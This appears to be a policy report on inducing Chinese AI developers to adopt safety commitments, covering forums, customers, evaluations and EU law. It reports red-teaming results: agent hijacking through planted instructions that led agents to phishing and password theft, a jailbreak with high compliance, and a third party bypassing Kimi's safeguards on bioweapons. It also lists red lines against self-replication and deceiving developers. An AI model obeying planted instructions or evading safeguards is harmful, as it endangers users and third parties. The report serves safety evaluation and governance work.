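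The two aims probably overlap most in cybersecurity and least where the victims would be abroad. An open-weight model that helps a foreign criminal does little political harm in Beijing unless the attack causes a diplomatic row. For now, companies face precise tests on content but get mostly general advice on severe risks, so they will put their effort into content, where failing has consequences. The government could correct this fairly easily by adding hacking and biology to the assessment companies already undergo before a launch, with a pass mark for each. It would still need another check for models that companies use only internally or release only abroad.

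### Does a company need Beijing's endorsement?

Beijing can help or hurt a company in many ways, but this probably does not give it a veto over every international commitment. The best evidence is that Zhipu signed at Seoul even though China itself did not adopt the leaders' declaration there. Zhipu's shares now trade in Hong Kong, so signing did not prevent it from getting permission to list. MiniMax and 01.AI later signed too.

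This doesn't prove that the three companies acted alone. They may have asked officials privately, and the government may have agreed beforehand without saying so in public. Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot may have stayed off the Seoul list because they feared official displeasure, saw too little benefit, or weren't pressed to join. The record fits the weaker claim that a company needs to be confident Beijing won't object.

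When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI urged slower frontier development in September 2026, China Daily called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and Global Times described Anthropic's proposal as a "Cold War playbook", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A Chinese developer that joined such a scheme would contradict the state press. But China Daily also complained that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". An invitation to help write the terms would answer that complaint better than a request to sign a finished text.

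A company may need permission to carry out a commitment even if it can sign one freely. Chinese rules in force since 2021 restrict companies from sharing undisclosed security flaws with foreign organisations, and Zhipu took down its public ledger of flaws in favour of state databases. If the ministries adopt the export draft, a company would probably need a licence from the commerce ministry to send the unreleased weights of a restricted model to a laboratory in London. It would not need one to provide API access or publish a list of risk thresholds, so a foreign organiser could start by asking for those.

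## Forums hosted by China or by neutral countries

A Chinese company that signs a safety pledge in London or Seoul has to consider how Beijing will view it. That worry is P in the decision rule, and it should be smaller if the host is China or a neutral country. The totals are consistent with this, since 17 companies signed the Alliance commitments and only three Chinese companies signed the Seoul ones. But the Alliance commitments were also easier to keep, so the totals can't separate the effect of the host from the effect of the terms. A fair test would offer companies the same text at both kinds of venue, and nobody seems to have tried that. Moving the signing also has a drawback for American developers, whose own P rises the closer the host is to Beijing politically.

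### The World AI Conference

The World AI Conference (WAIC), held each July in Shanghai, is largely a trade fair. In 2026 it drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations and 1,568 experts, including 432 foreign speakers, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Chinese developers go there to find customers and to be seen by officials, and in 2026 Xi attended for the first time. The organisers could therefore reserve something that companies want, such as a place on the main stage, for developers that have published a safety framework, but they don't appear to have done so.

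Chinese institutions already use the conference to announce safety promises. CAICT released its revision of the Alliance commitments on the opening day in 2025. Concordia AI also runs a safety forum there. The speakers it highlighted in 2026 were the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former White House science adviser Alondra Nelson, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill. None of the five runs an AI company, although they discussed open weights and self-improving AI, which are matters for developers.

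A Chinese developer could sign a stricter pledge at WAIC with little political risk, in front of foreign scientists whose approval might be valuable. So far, nobody has offered Chinese developers such a pledge to sign there.

Western companies with Chinese customers attend WAIC. Tesla, which builds cars in Shanghai, has exhibited there. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so they have nothing to sell at WAIC, and they would have to explain to the US government why they signed a pledge in Shanghai. A pledge launched at WAIC would probably attract Chinese companies but few of the American developers whose models are ahead of theirs.

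### WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the 2025 conference. It might originally have included developers. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described it as a platform for governments, technology companies, universities and international organisations.

WAICO emerged as an organisation of states. On 16 July 2026, the day before WAIC opened, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Caixin Global (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia among them. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement,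 Xinhua reported, citing the foreign ministry. An opinion article in The Business Times noted that the first 29 included no G7 or EU country, but said WAICO could influence how the world uses AI without any formal authority.

According to the magazine India's World, WAICO has a council and a secretariat, and its mandate covers training and infrastructure for poorer countries, technical standards, compatibility between systems, open-source AI and coordination with the UN. A summary by Kazakhstan's government, reproduced in Mail.ru's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*, also lists common approaches to governance and safe development, for civilian purposes only. Neither account mentions seats for companies or a pledge they could sign.

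Chinese AI companies could profit from the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's foreign ministry wants WAICO to concentrate on practical cooperation with developing countries, which will need models and data centres. Chinese developers are the obvious candidates to supply them, and the commerce ministry's draft export rules would make it easier to send technology to other members. WAICO could turn this business into an inducement by choosing only suppliers that had tested whether their models help with hacking and biological weapons. No US or EU law prevents this, and the burden on members would be small.

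The members' own priorities are a bigger obstacle. At WAICO's first meeting, in Beijing, an Iranian foreign ministry official called for all countries to have fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Iran also proposed an AI ethics department, and another Iranian official said some members had received the idea well. That department could write conditions for suppliers, but governments that want cheap models quickly have little reason to insist on tests that would delay them.

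WAICO membership is a poor reward because China offers it to almost everyone. Before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*, which cites the South China Morning Post. China also invited the European Commission, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, which cites the Brussels outlet Rapporteur. This openness makes WAICO look generous compared with the American clubs, but it leaves WAICO with nothing to withhold from a country whose developers skip their tests.

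### The State Department's draft letter

The US government has considered making countries choose between its AI initiatives and China's. In August 2026, Reuters' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race with China* described a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement" in June. The letter warned them that membership of Pax Silica, the US-led initiative on AI supply chains, "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It didn't mention China, but an American official confirmed its purpose.

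The letter was undated, and Reuters could not determine when the department would send it or whether it would change the text first. About two dozen countries had joined Pax Silica by then. Kazakhstan, which has minerals that chipmakers need, was the only one known to have also joined WAICO.

The United States has some means of applying pressure. Pax Silica members get access to shared investment projects, and Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, all founding members of WAICO, have needed US licences for most advanced chips since November. (Singapore and Thailand face the same rule and were not among WAICO's founders, so membership is probably not the reason for it.)

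The letter concerns governments and would not forbid a company to sign anything, so its effect on safety commitments would be indirect. A country in both camps is well placed to host talks between American and Chinese developers, or to tell one side what the other has promised. Kazakhstan is the only such country, and if it had to leave one camp, there would be none. American developers would also conclude that their government disliked Chinese-led forums in general, and would be even less likely to sign a text under WAICO's name. The draft makes no exception for work on safety, though Washington could add one without giving up anything on chips or minerals.

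### Singapore's research consensus

Singapore has had more success in bringing both sides together. In April 2025 it invited more than 100 people from 11 countries to a one-day conference on AI safety research, timed to coincide with a large machine-learning conference that many of them were attending anyway. The meeting produced the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in May.

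The document divides safety research into three parts: assessing the risks of a system, building systems that are trustworthy from the start, and controlling them after deployment. It also explains why rivals might cooperate on some safety work, which protects everyone and gives a company little competitive advantage. It compares AI companies to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but share information about what makes aircraft crash. Rivals might be able to share ways of checking that a model has not been tampered with, but methods that also make a model more capable are harder to share.

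Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI took part in the Singapore conference. The Chinese participants came mainly from universities and institutes, including Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. None of the seven main Chinese developers seems to have played a prominent part. Western companies will evidently attend a meeting with Chinese participants if Singapore hosts it, but the conference doesn't show that Chinese companies will.

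It was also easy to support. A list of research priorities does not require anyone to test a model or delay a release, so C is close to zero. A Chinese developer that joined the next round would learn early what its competitors consider worth studying and gain some contact with their safety staff. To get a commitment in return, Singapore could limit a working group on shared test methods to companies that contributed their own results.

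Singapore's neutrality has limits. It was a founding participant in Pax Silica and in the network of safety institutes that left China out. But it hosts the regional offices of many Chinese technology companies, and its government is on good terms with Beijing. Singapore may be as neutral as a country with the necessary expertise can be.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are private meetings of senior scientists. They first met at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, then in Beijing in March 2024, Venice that September and Shanghai in July 2025. Most of these host countries are not neutral, but the meetings alternate between Europe and China, and scientists rather than governments sign the resulting statements.

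The Beijing statement is the most useful here because it lists five red lines, which the Alliance commitments lack. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek undue power, substantially help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Nor should it be able to mislead its makers about whether it could cross one of the other lines. In Venice the participants proposed that developers whose models exceed a set threshold should have to make a strong case that those models are safe before deploying them. In Shanghai they asked governments to agree on red lines that outsiders can verify.

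Most of the Chinese participants were academics, such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao, or former officials, such as Fu Ying. The main exception was the developer Zhipu, whose chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing statement about ten weeks before the company signed the Seoul commitments. Zhipu thus accepted the idea of red lines first at a meeting in Beijing and then at one that two American allies had organised, which suggests that the host mattered little to it. The host may have mattered more to the companies that signed neither document.

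The Beijing statement is also evidence that a pledge made in China need not be weak. Scientists organised the dialogue that produced it, while CAICT led the Alliance commitments, and this probably explains the difference in strength better than the location does. But people sign these statements as individuals, so Zhang's signature put his name beside those of Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton without committing Zhipu to anything. An organiser could ask the companies whose executives attend to formally adopt the same five red lines, with a test for each.

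### The United Nations

China says it prefers the UN to lead. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in October 2023, supports discussing an international AI institution within the UN framework, and China (2025) submitted the initiative to a UN commission on science and technology two years later. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) does not fit this policy neatly. Caixin Global notes that it operates outside the UN system, while Beijing presented it in 2025 as a "useful supplement" to the UN, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*.

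Secretary-General António Guterres accepted this description. He attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said that AI could not be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly report on the opportunities and risks of AI, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments to which companies and other interested groups can contribute. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

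No more than two panel members may share a nationality or an employer. One of the two Chinese members is Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud and a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. He is the panel's closest link to a Chinese developer, but he doesn't represent Alibaba on the panel. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

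Neither body has anything for a company to sign. A developer that contributes to the dialogue can put its case to many governments at once without changing how it tests models. An older UN programme, the Global Compact, could serve as a pattern. Companies that join accept ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and must report on their progress. The Compact removes companies that stop reporting. It doesn't check whether the reports are true, so it mainly rewards disclosure, but even that is more than the Seoul organisers have done.

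A UN pledge would probably have the lowest P for a Chinese company. Beijing asked for UN leadership, and the state press could hardly call the result a Cold War plot. Western firms might also join, since many already belong to the Global Compact, but American developers would have to weigh their government's hostility to the UN's role, which was clear from the vote on the panel. The greater difficulty is that so many governments would have to accept the text that negotiators would probably drop specific thresholds for hacking or biology, and the pledge might then require almost nothing.

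### Parallel pledges and equivalence

Each additional forum can produce another document, and a company could then sign the least demanding one. A minister or customer told that two developers had both "made safety commitments" would not know that only one had promised to stop at a threshold. This has already happened with the Seoul and Alliance texts.

A single worldwide pledge would avoid the problem, but one may never be made. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that several institutions with overlapping tasks would govern AI, and events since then support this. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, places WAICO within a contest between China and the United States that is partly over who sets the world's rules for AI. Neither country is likely to give up its own forum for the other's.

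The more practical course is to write separate texts that somebody can later compare and recognise as equivalent. In 2023, Singapore and the United States kept their own documents but published a table matching Singapore's AI Verify testing framework to the risk-management framework of the US standards institute. A similar table for the Seoul and Alliance commitments would have gaps, because the Alliance commitments have no equivalent of the Seoul promises on thresholds and on stopping.

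The Seoul organisers should not recognise the Alliance commitments as equal until those spaces are filled. If they did so today, a company would get the same benefit from signing, S, for a lower C, and Western developers could fairly ask for the softer terms too. Once both texts contained the same thresholds and the same promise to stop, C would be equal, and a company's only remaining reason to prefer one text would be the difference in P, which a choice of hosts is supposed to remove. Alibaba could then sign in Shanghai and Google in Geneva, and both would be making the same promise.

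Matching wording would still be weak evidence of how developers act. The Chinese signatories made commitments but lack safety frameworks, so recognition should also depend on publishing those frameworks. Recognising each other's test results would go further, but that is a job for standards bodies.

Outsiders can also compare models, whichever pledge a company has signed. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched the second version of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform at WAIC in July. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI can't penalise developers, but it is based in Beijing, so Chinese companies would find it harder to dismiss its results as an American attack.

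## Foreign customers of Chinese open-weight models

Foreign customers can offer Chinese developers revenue, which no forum does. They can refuse to buy until they see evidence of safety, without waiting for a treaty or summit. This works as an inducement only if enough customers ask for the evidence and their money reaches the developer, but much of the money spent on using open-weight models goes elsewhere.

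### How the models reach users abroad

Foreign users who download an open model's weights, usually from Hugging Face, run them on their own or rented machines and pay the developer nothing. Users who don't want to run a model themselves can pay its developer for an app, a coding subscription or access through an API. They can also pay another company, such as a cloud provider, that hosts its own copy. The host keeps the money unless the licence entitles the developer to a share.

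DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone sell access to the model without paying DeepSeek. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, are stricter. A company that sells access to AI models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. The licence doesn't specify that agreement's terms, so Moonshot can presumably ask for a fee.

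Downloads are the most quoted measure of foreign use and probably the least informative. Chinese state media reported in January 2026 that downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models from Hugging Face had passed 700 million. That figure counts downloads rather than customers, so a company whose software fetches the same model every night is counted each time. Downloads also vary a great deal between developers. DeepSeek's rose by nearly 1,000 per cent between January and September 2025, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by NIST, the US standards institute. But Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which NIST's CAISI considered the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, had only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek's R1 had in the same period after its own release.

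Token counts measure actual use. In August 2026, before releasing GLM-5.3-Flash, Zhipu put it on OpenRouter and the coding tool OpenCode anonymously, under the name Ox-Alpha. Within a week it was the most-used model on both, with more than 62 trillion tokens in six days, according to Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Colville notes that Xinhua and People's Daily use OpenRouter's list, which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash led in October, to judge how popular Chinese models are abroad, so a high ranking may also help a developer at home.

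### What the accounts show

MiniMax and Zhipu both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, but only MiniMax's figures clearly show foreign sales. Its prospectus put the foreign share at over 70 per cent of revenue for the first nine months of 2025. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports a share of 60.8 per cent, or $70.8 million out of $116.6 million, down from 71.8 per cent a year earlier. The share fell because sales in mainland China grew more than fivefold, while foreign sales more than tripled.

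In the first half of 2025, Zhipu made 85 per cent of its revenue by installing models on customers' own premises, mostly in China. A year later, 86.5 per cent of its revenue, about $123 million, came from its open platform and API. The revenue note in its accounts breaks down sales by type of service, not by country, so it doesn't show how much of this came from abroad.

Selling access to a model is still a low-margin business. MiniMax kept 17.9 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct costs of providing the service, and Zhipu kept 24.6 cents on its platform and API. Both then spent far more on research than they had left. An extra dollar of foreign sales is therefore worth only about 20 cents to them before research and overheads, which limits how much they will spend to win it.

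### National bans on DeepSeek

Several governments restricted DeepSeek soon after it became famous. In January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data after it claimed that European law did not apply to it. Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from government devices within days. The Czech government banned it from public administration that July because Chinese companies have to cooperate with the Chinese state.

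South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent, including sending what they typed to a ByteDance affiliate. DeepSeek stopped offering new downloads of the app in February 2025, revised its privacy policy, and restored the downloads in late April. A foreign regulator had withheld something DeepSeek wanted and returned it once DeepSeek changed its conduct, which is how K, the conduct-dependent benefit in the decision rule, is supposed to work. However, the regulator was concerned with privacy and asked for nothing on hacking or biology.

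These bans hurt DeepSeek less than the headlines suggested. They cover its app or its use by officials, and generally leave private companies free to download its model weights. DeepSeek also earns nothing from most people who download them.

### CAISI's evaluations

CAISI's reports may influence private buyers more than the bans do, because they compare particular models on tasks that businesses care about. The September 2025 report compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some of the tests measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads during a task. Agents using R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents using leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. When testers used a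 common jailbreak, R1-0528 also complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did much better on hijacking in July 2026. CAISI used the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks against each model, but none of the 31 succeeded against GLM-5.2. An automated search for new attacks took longer to defeat GLM-5.2 than other open-weight models, but less time than it took to defeat the closed American models, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

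GLM-5.2's results in the same report suggest that it responds more to how a hacking request is worded than to what the request would produce. It refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose. But when CAISI asked it to build working exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, without stating a malicious purpose, it refused none of the ten tasks.

CAISI and its British counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3 and published the results a week after the model came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of ten tries.

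CAISI also measures how often models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of them when questioned in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English, so an English-speaking customer might hardly notice the censorship.

### Weaknesses in the tests

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, so its tests left out any filters that Zhipu adds to its API. For the safeguard tests, the American models ran with their developers' filters on. CAISI acknowledges that testing through the API might have given different results. The comparison is fair for a customer who plans to run GLM-5.2 alone, but may be too harsh for one who plans to buy access from Zhipu.

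Some of the tests are also small. UK AISI and CAISI based their overall estimate of K3's hacking ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Their simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which inflates a model's results, but they capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, which may lower the results of a model that needs many tokens to make progress. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on the exploit benchmark in CAISI's own report and 24 per cent in the joint one later that month, so a gap of two or three points is weak evidence for buyers comparing models.

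The US government also has a stake in the results. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the DeepSeek report to announce that "American AI dominates", and NIST claimed in its summary that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. NIST based this claim on one American model that cost 35 per cent less, on average, for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Comparing the cost of finishing a task instead of the price per token is reasonable, but many paying customers evidently reached a different conclusion.

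None of this is enough to explain a gap as large as 94 per cent against 8. A developer that thinks the comparison is unfair could publish test results for its API with the filters on and let outsiders repeat the tests.

### Which worries could a safety commitment answer?

A safety commitment can address only some of buyers' worries about Chinese models. Buyers can resolve others by running the models on their own servers.

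| Worry | Would a safety commitment with published tests help? | Would self-hosting help? |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers hijack an agent | Yes | No |
| The model helps criminals | Yes, on the developer's own service | No, because users can remove the safeguards |
| The model writes insecure code | Yes, if the tests cover it | No |
| Answers follow the Party's line | Only a little | Only if the user retrains the model |
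| Chinese authorities obtain customers' data | No | Yes |
| Washington punishes users of Chinese AI | No | No |

Censorship and security can overlap. The security firm CrowdStrike found that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when the prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China, according to Just Security. A developer could test for this problem and fix it without publishing anything about those subjects.

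Chinese jurisdiction is much harder to deal with. When the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024, it reasoned that Russian law could force the company to help Russian intelligence, however well the product worked. The same reasoning would apply to Moonshot even if Kimi passed every test. A safety commitment also can't protect a customer from American foreign policy. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reported both Washington's plan to make countries pick a side and its efforts to limit China's progress. A good score on a hijacking test wouldn't satisfy either aim.

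Self-hosting is the best answer to customers' worry about sending data to China, but it deprives developers of revenue. A company in the buyer's own country could instead host the model and pay the developer a fee, which would also keep the data out of China. Moonshot's licence for K3 allows this.

Chinese developers currently give careful buyers little safety information. According to Mint, DeepSeek advises customers to restrict what agents may do and to require human approval for significant operations, while Alibaba and Tencent have general frameworks covering areas such as privacy, data and human oversight. These measures are sensible, but a bank's security team needs test results for the particular model it wants to buy.

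### When publishing evidence pays

Whether a developer gains from publishing such results depends on how many customers want them. Let F be its yearly foreign revenue, a the share that comes from buyers who ask for safety evidence, g the expected growth in sales to those buyers if they get it, m the gross margin and T the yearly cost of testing and publishing. Publishing pays when

F × a × g × m > T

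Suppose F is $140 million, about twice what MiniMax earned abroad in half a year, a is 20 per cent, g is 30 per cent, m is 20 per cent and T is $1 million. The margin, m, is close to real ones, but a, g and T are only illustrative. Buyers who ask for evidence then account for $28 million of sales. Publishing raises that by $8.4 million, of which the developer keeps $1.68 million after direct costs. Subtracting T leaves a gain of $680,000.

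That gain is small and easily lost. The developer breaks even when about 12 per cent of its revenue comes from buyers who ask, and loses money at 10 per cent. Testing costs much the same for a small company as for a large one, so with the other numbers unchanged, a developer needs about $83 million of foreign revenue to break even. If it sees only an even chance of results good enough to publish, the expected gain falls to $840,000, which is less than the tests cost. Developers whose models have the most problems therefore have the least commercial reason to test them.

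Delaying a model's release can cost as much as testing the model. Two weeks of foreign sales are worth about $5.4 million, or $1.08 million after direct costs. A developer wouldn't lose all of that, since customers can keep using the previous model, but losing two-thirds would cancel the gain.

The next table uses the same numbers and assumes all foreign use goes through one route. The 5 per cent licence fee is also invented.

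| How customers use the model | Extra sales | Developer's extra profit | After $1 million of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | $8.4 million | $1.68 million | Gains $0.68 million |
| Foreign host paying a 5% fee | $8.4 million | $0.42 million | Loses $0.58 million |
| Self-hosting | None | None | Loses $1 million |

A company that runs the model itself may value the evidence as much as an API customer does, but it pays the developer nothing. Developers usually offer their models in more than one way, and one set of tests can cover them all, although self-hosters need results without the API's filters. So a developer with a large API business could pay for testing and let self-hosters read the results for free. A developer that only gives away weights would need another source of money for testing.

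The formula leaves out two things that could make testing more attractive. Some buyers may not buy until they see evidence, and F excludes them because they spend nothing now. Investors may also care more about growth than about this year's margin. Zhipu raised about 27 billion yuan from one share sale in July 2026, about 28 times its revenue for the previous six months. For a company financed this way, winning a well-known foreign customer could be worth far more than the profit on the contract.

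Zhipu told its shareholders much the same in its results announcement. It argued that safety is not just a cost, because enterprise customers rely on outside confirmation of security work when they decide whether to put a model into their systems. The argument is reasonable, but Zhipu's evidence was weak. It cited the software flaws that its models had found and its public ledger of them. Finding flaws in other people's software shows that a model is good at hacking, but it doesn't show customers whether the model refuses to help a criminal.

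### Moonshot and Mindgard

In July 2026, researchers at Mindgard, a British security company, bypassed the safeguards of two of Moonshot's Kimi models, K2.6 and K3 Swarm. The models then discussed biological weapons and assassinations, and suggested further ideas. Mindgard did not establish whether any of the information would work, according to Ghosh in *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*. The company also warned that hackers could use a jailbroken K2.6 to run code on the computers connected to it and reach the internet.

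Mindgard said it had told Moonshot of its findings by 27 July. They became public in September, when Moonshot told the BBC that it was conducting an internal review and discussing the matter with Mindgard. Moonshot did not dispute the results and welcomed outside testing, but it criticised Mindgard for publishing, according to the Israeli news site Ynet. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, replied that Mindgard had withheld the key details of the method.

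Foreign scrutiny did produce a response, and a more polite one than a company might have given to researchers from a rival country. Publicity was probably part of the reason, since Moonshot had known about the problem for weeks before it announced the review, although it may have started work privately before then. The review also required little of Moonshot, which did not promise to publish its findings or delay a model.

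Moonshot took a more costly step on 24 October, when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed hacking-related material from the training data and practice environments while keeping the model's general coding skills. It planned to release the weights by 4 November. This approach suits open models better than teaching them to refuse, because users can strip out refusals fairly easily but have to supply missing knowledge themselves. Moonshot was giving up some business, because some customers want a model that can hack, if only to test their own defences.

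Beijing's proposed export controls are at least as likely an explanation for Moonshot's change as Mindgard's findings. The commerce ministry had proposed the controls, which cover AI used for hacking, eight days earlier. Moonshot's change also concerned hacking, while the most alarming part of Mindgard's findings concerned biological weapons.

Moonshot's stated aim was also modest. It wants to avoid open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). K3 could already attack a poorly defended network, but it would have met this standard because it was well behind the best American models. As the American models improve, Moonshot could release increasingly dangerous weights and still meet the standard. A fixed threshold would be better, such as a promise to withhold the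 weights of any model that completes the simulated network attack in more than a set number of attempts.

### Do buyers care?

An obvious objection is that customers choose models on price and performance and ignore safety. The use of Ox-Alpha is good evidence for this, since developers sent trillions of tokens to the model without knowing which company had made it or how that company tested for biological risks. MiniMax tripled its foreign sales although METR had found no safety framework from the company as recently as December 2025. DeepSeek's downloads rose sharply while governments were banning its app.

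Weak safeguards even attract some buyers. Just Security lists the lack of guardrails among the qualities of K3 that delighted technologists, and Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after its own breach because American models refused to help. A developer that published evidence of stricter refusals might lose some of these customers, for whom g in the formula would then be negative.

But people who try an anonymous model on OpenRouter are not typical AI buyers. They can switch models in minutes and often have little to lose. A hospital or an insurer signs longer contracts, has auditors, and will be in trouble if an agent leaks its records. Even Zhipu's existing customers seem willing to pay more for a better model, since its average API price roughly doubled in 2026 while use grew more than fortyfold. Whether they would pay more for a safer one is unknown, because hardly any Chinese developer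 has offered them evidence that its models are safer.

The objection therefore probably holds for most customers today, but not for a minority with larger budgets. Those customers are also more likely to worry about hijacked agents than about biological weapons, since a hijacked agent harms the customer while a biological attack harms everyone. Without outside intervention, the market might produce good evidence about the risk of hijacking but almost none about the risk of biological weapons.

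Large hosts could correct some of this. Microsoft announced in 2025 that it would host DeepSeek's R1 and claimed to have tested it, but its documentation now leaves risk and safety evaluation of such models to the customer. Amazon and Google have never publicly claimed to have tested any Chinese model specifically, according to a Just Security article. The article recommends that NIST write standards that cloud companies and large buyers could adopt, and says $60 million a year would fund a robust CAISI, including regular tests of Chinese models. But it also recommends that the United States weaken China's AI developers however their models score on tests, and a developer that expected to lose its American customers anyway would have no reason to pay for testing.

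Any large cloud host that wants to sell K3 has to negotiate with Moonshot first, so it could ask for hacking and biology test results in the contract that sets the fee, without waiting for Washington. Moonshot would get paying customers who trust the host with their data, and the host could drop the model if the results proved false. A host below the $20 million limit could still offer K3 without asking for anything, but large banks, the customers most likely to want the evidence, are unlikely to buy from it.

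## The European market and the EU code of practice

The European Union can require Chinese developers by law to provide evidence of safety, which foreign customers can only request. The EU's AI Act sets conditions for offering AI models to some 450 million people, wherever the developer is based. Developers have to meet these conditions whether or not they have signed anything, and the EU can shut those that fail to comply out of the market. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives developers an easier way to show that they comply.

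### Duties of a foreign developer

The Act's rules for general-purpose models cover almost any large language model. The European Commission enforces them through its AI Office. The company responsible for complying is the "provider", which develops the model and places it on the EU market under its own name. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is on the market once people in the EU can get it through an API, a download, a cloud service or an app. Moonshot is therefore probably the provider of Kimi even when a French company uses it through an American cloud.

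*Article 53*, the European Commission's online copy of the law, lists four basic duties. A provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. None of these duties requires a company to test whether its model helps with hacking or biological weapons.

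A provider from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it, by written mandate, before the model goes on the market, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The AI Office therefore has a contact in the EU, but the provider is liable for any fines.

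Open-weight developers can be exempt from the two documentation duties and the need for a representative, but they still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary. To qualify, they must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it without monetisation. DeepSeek's MIT licence probably meets these conditions, but Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 probably doesn't because it requires large hosts to negotiate a separate agreement.

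### When a model poses systemic risk

A model loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model that took more than 10^25 calculations to train. The largest Chinese training runs, at an estimated 2 × 10^25, already exceed the Act's threshold, which is a tenth of the one in China's draft export controls.

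Outsiders can only partly check which models are above the threshold. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, but only the developer knows how much text it trained on. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B uses 95 billion parameters for each token, so by the usual formula it would cross the threshold after training on about 17.5 trillion tokens (10^25 divided by 6 × 95 billion). If Alibaba doesn't publish the number of tokens, the AI Office has to ask for it.

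A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will reach the threshold. It can argue that the model still falls short of the most advanced ones, as a Chinese developer several months behind the leaders might well do, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. Zhipu could make the same argument about the Seoul commitments, but nobody had the job of ruling on it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which matters for developers like DeepSeek that get strong results from relatively little computing.

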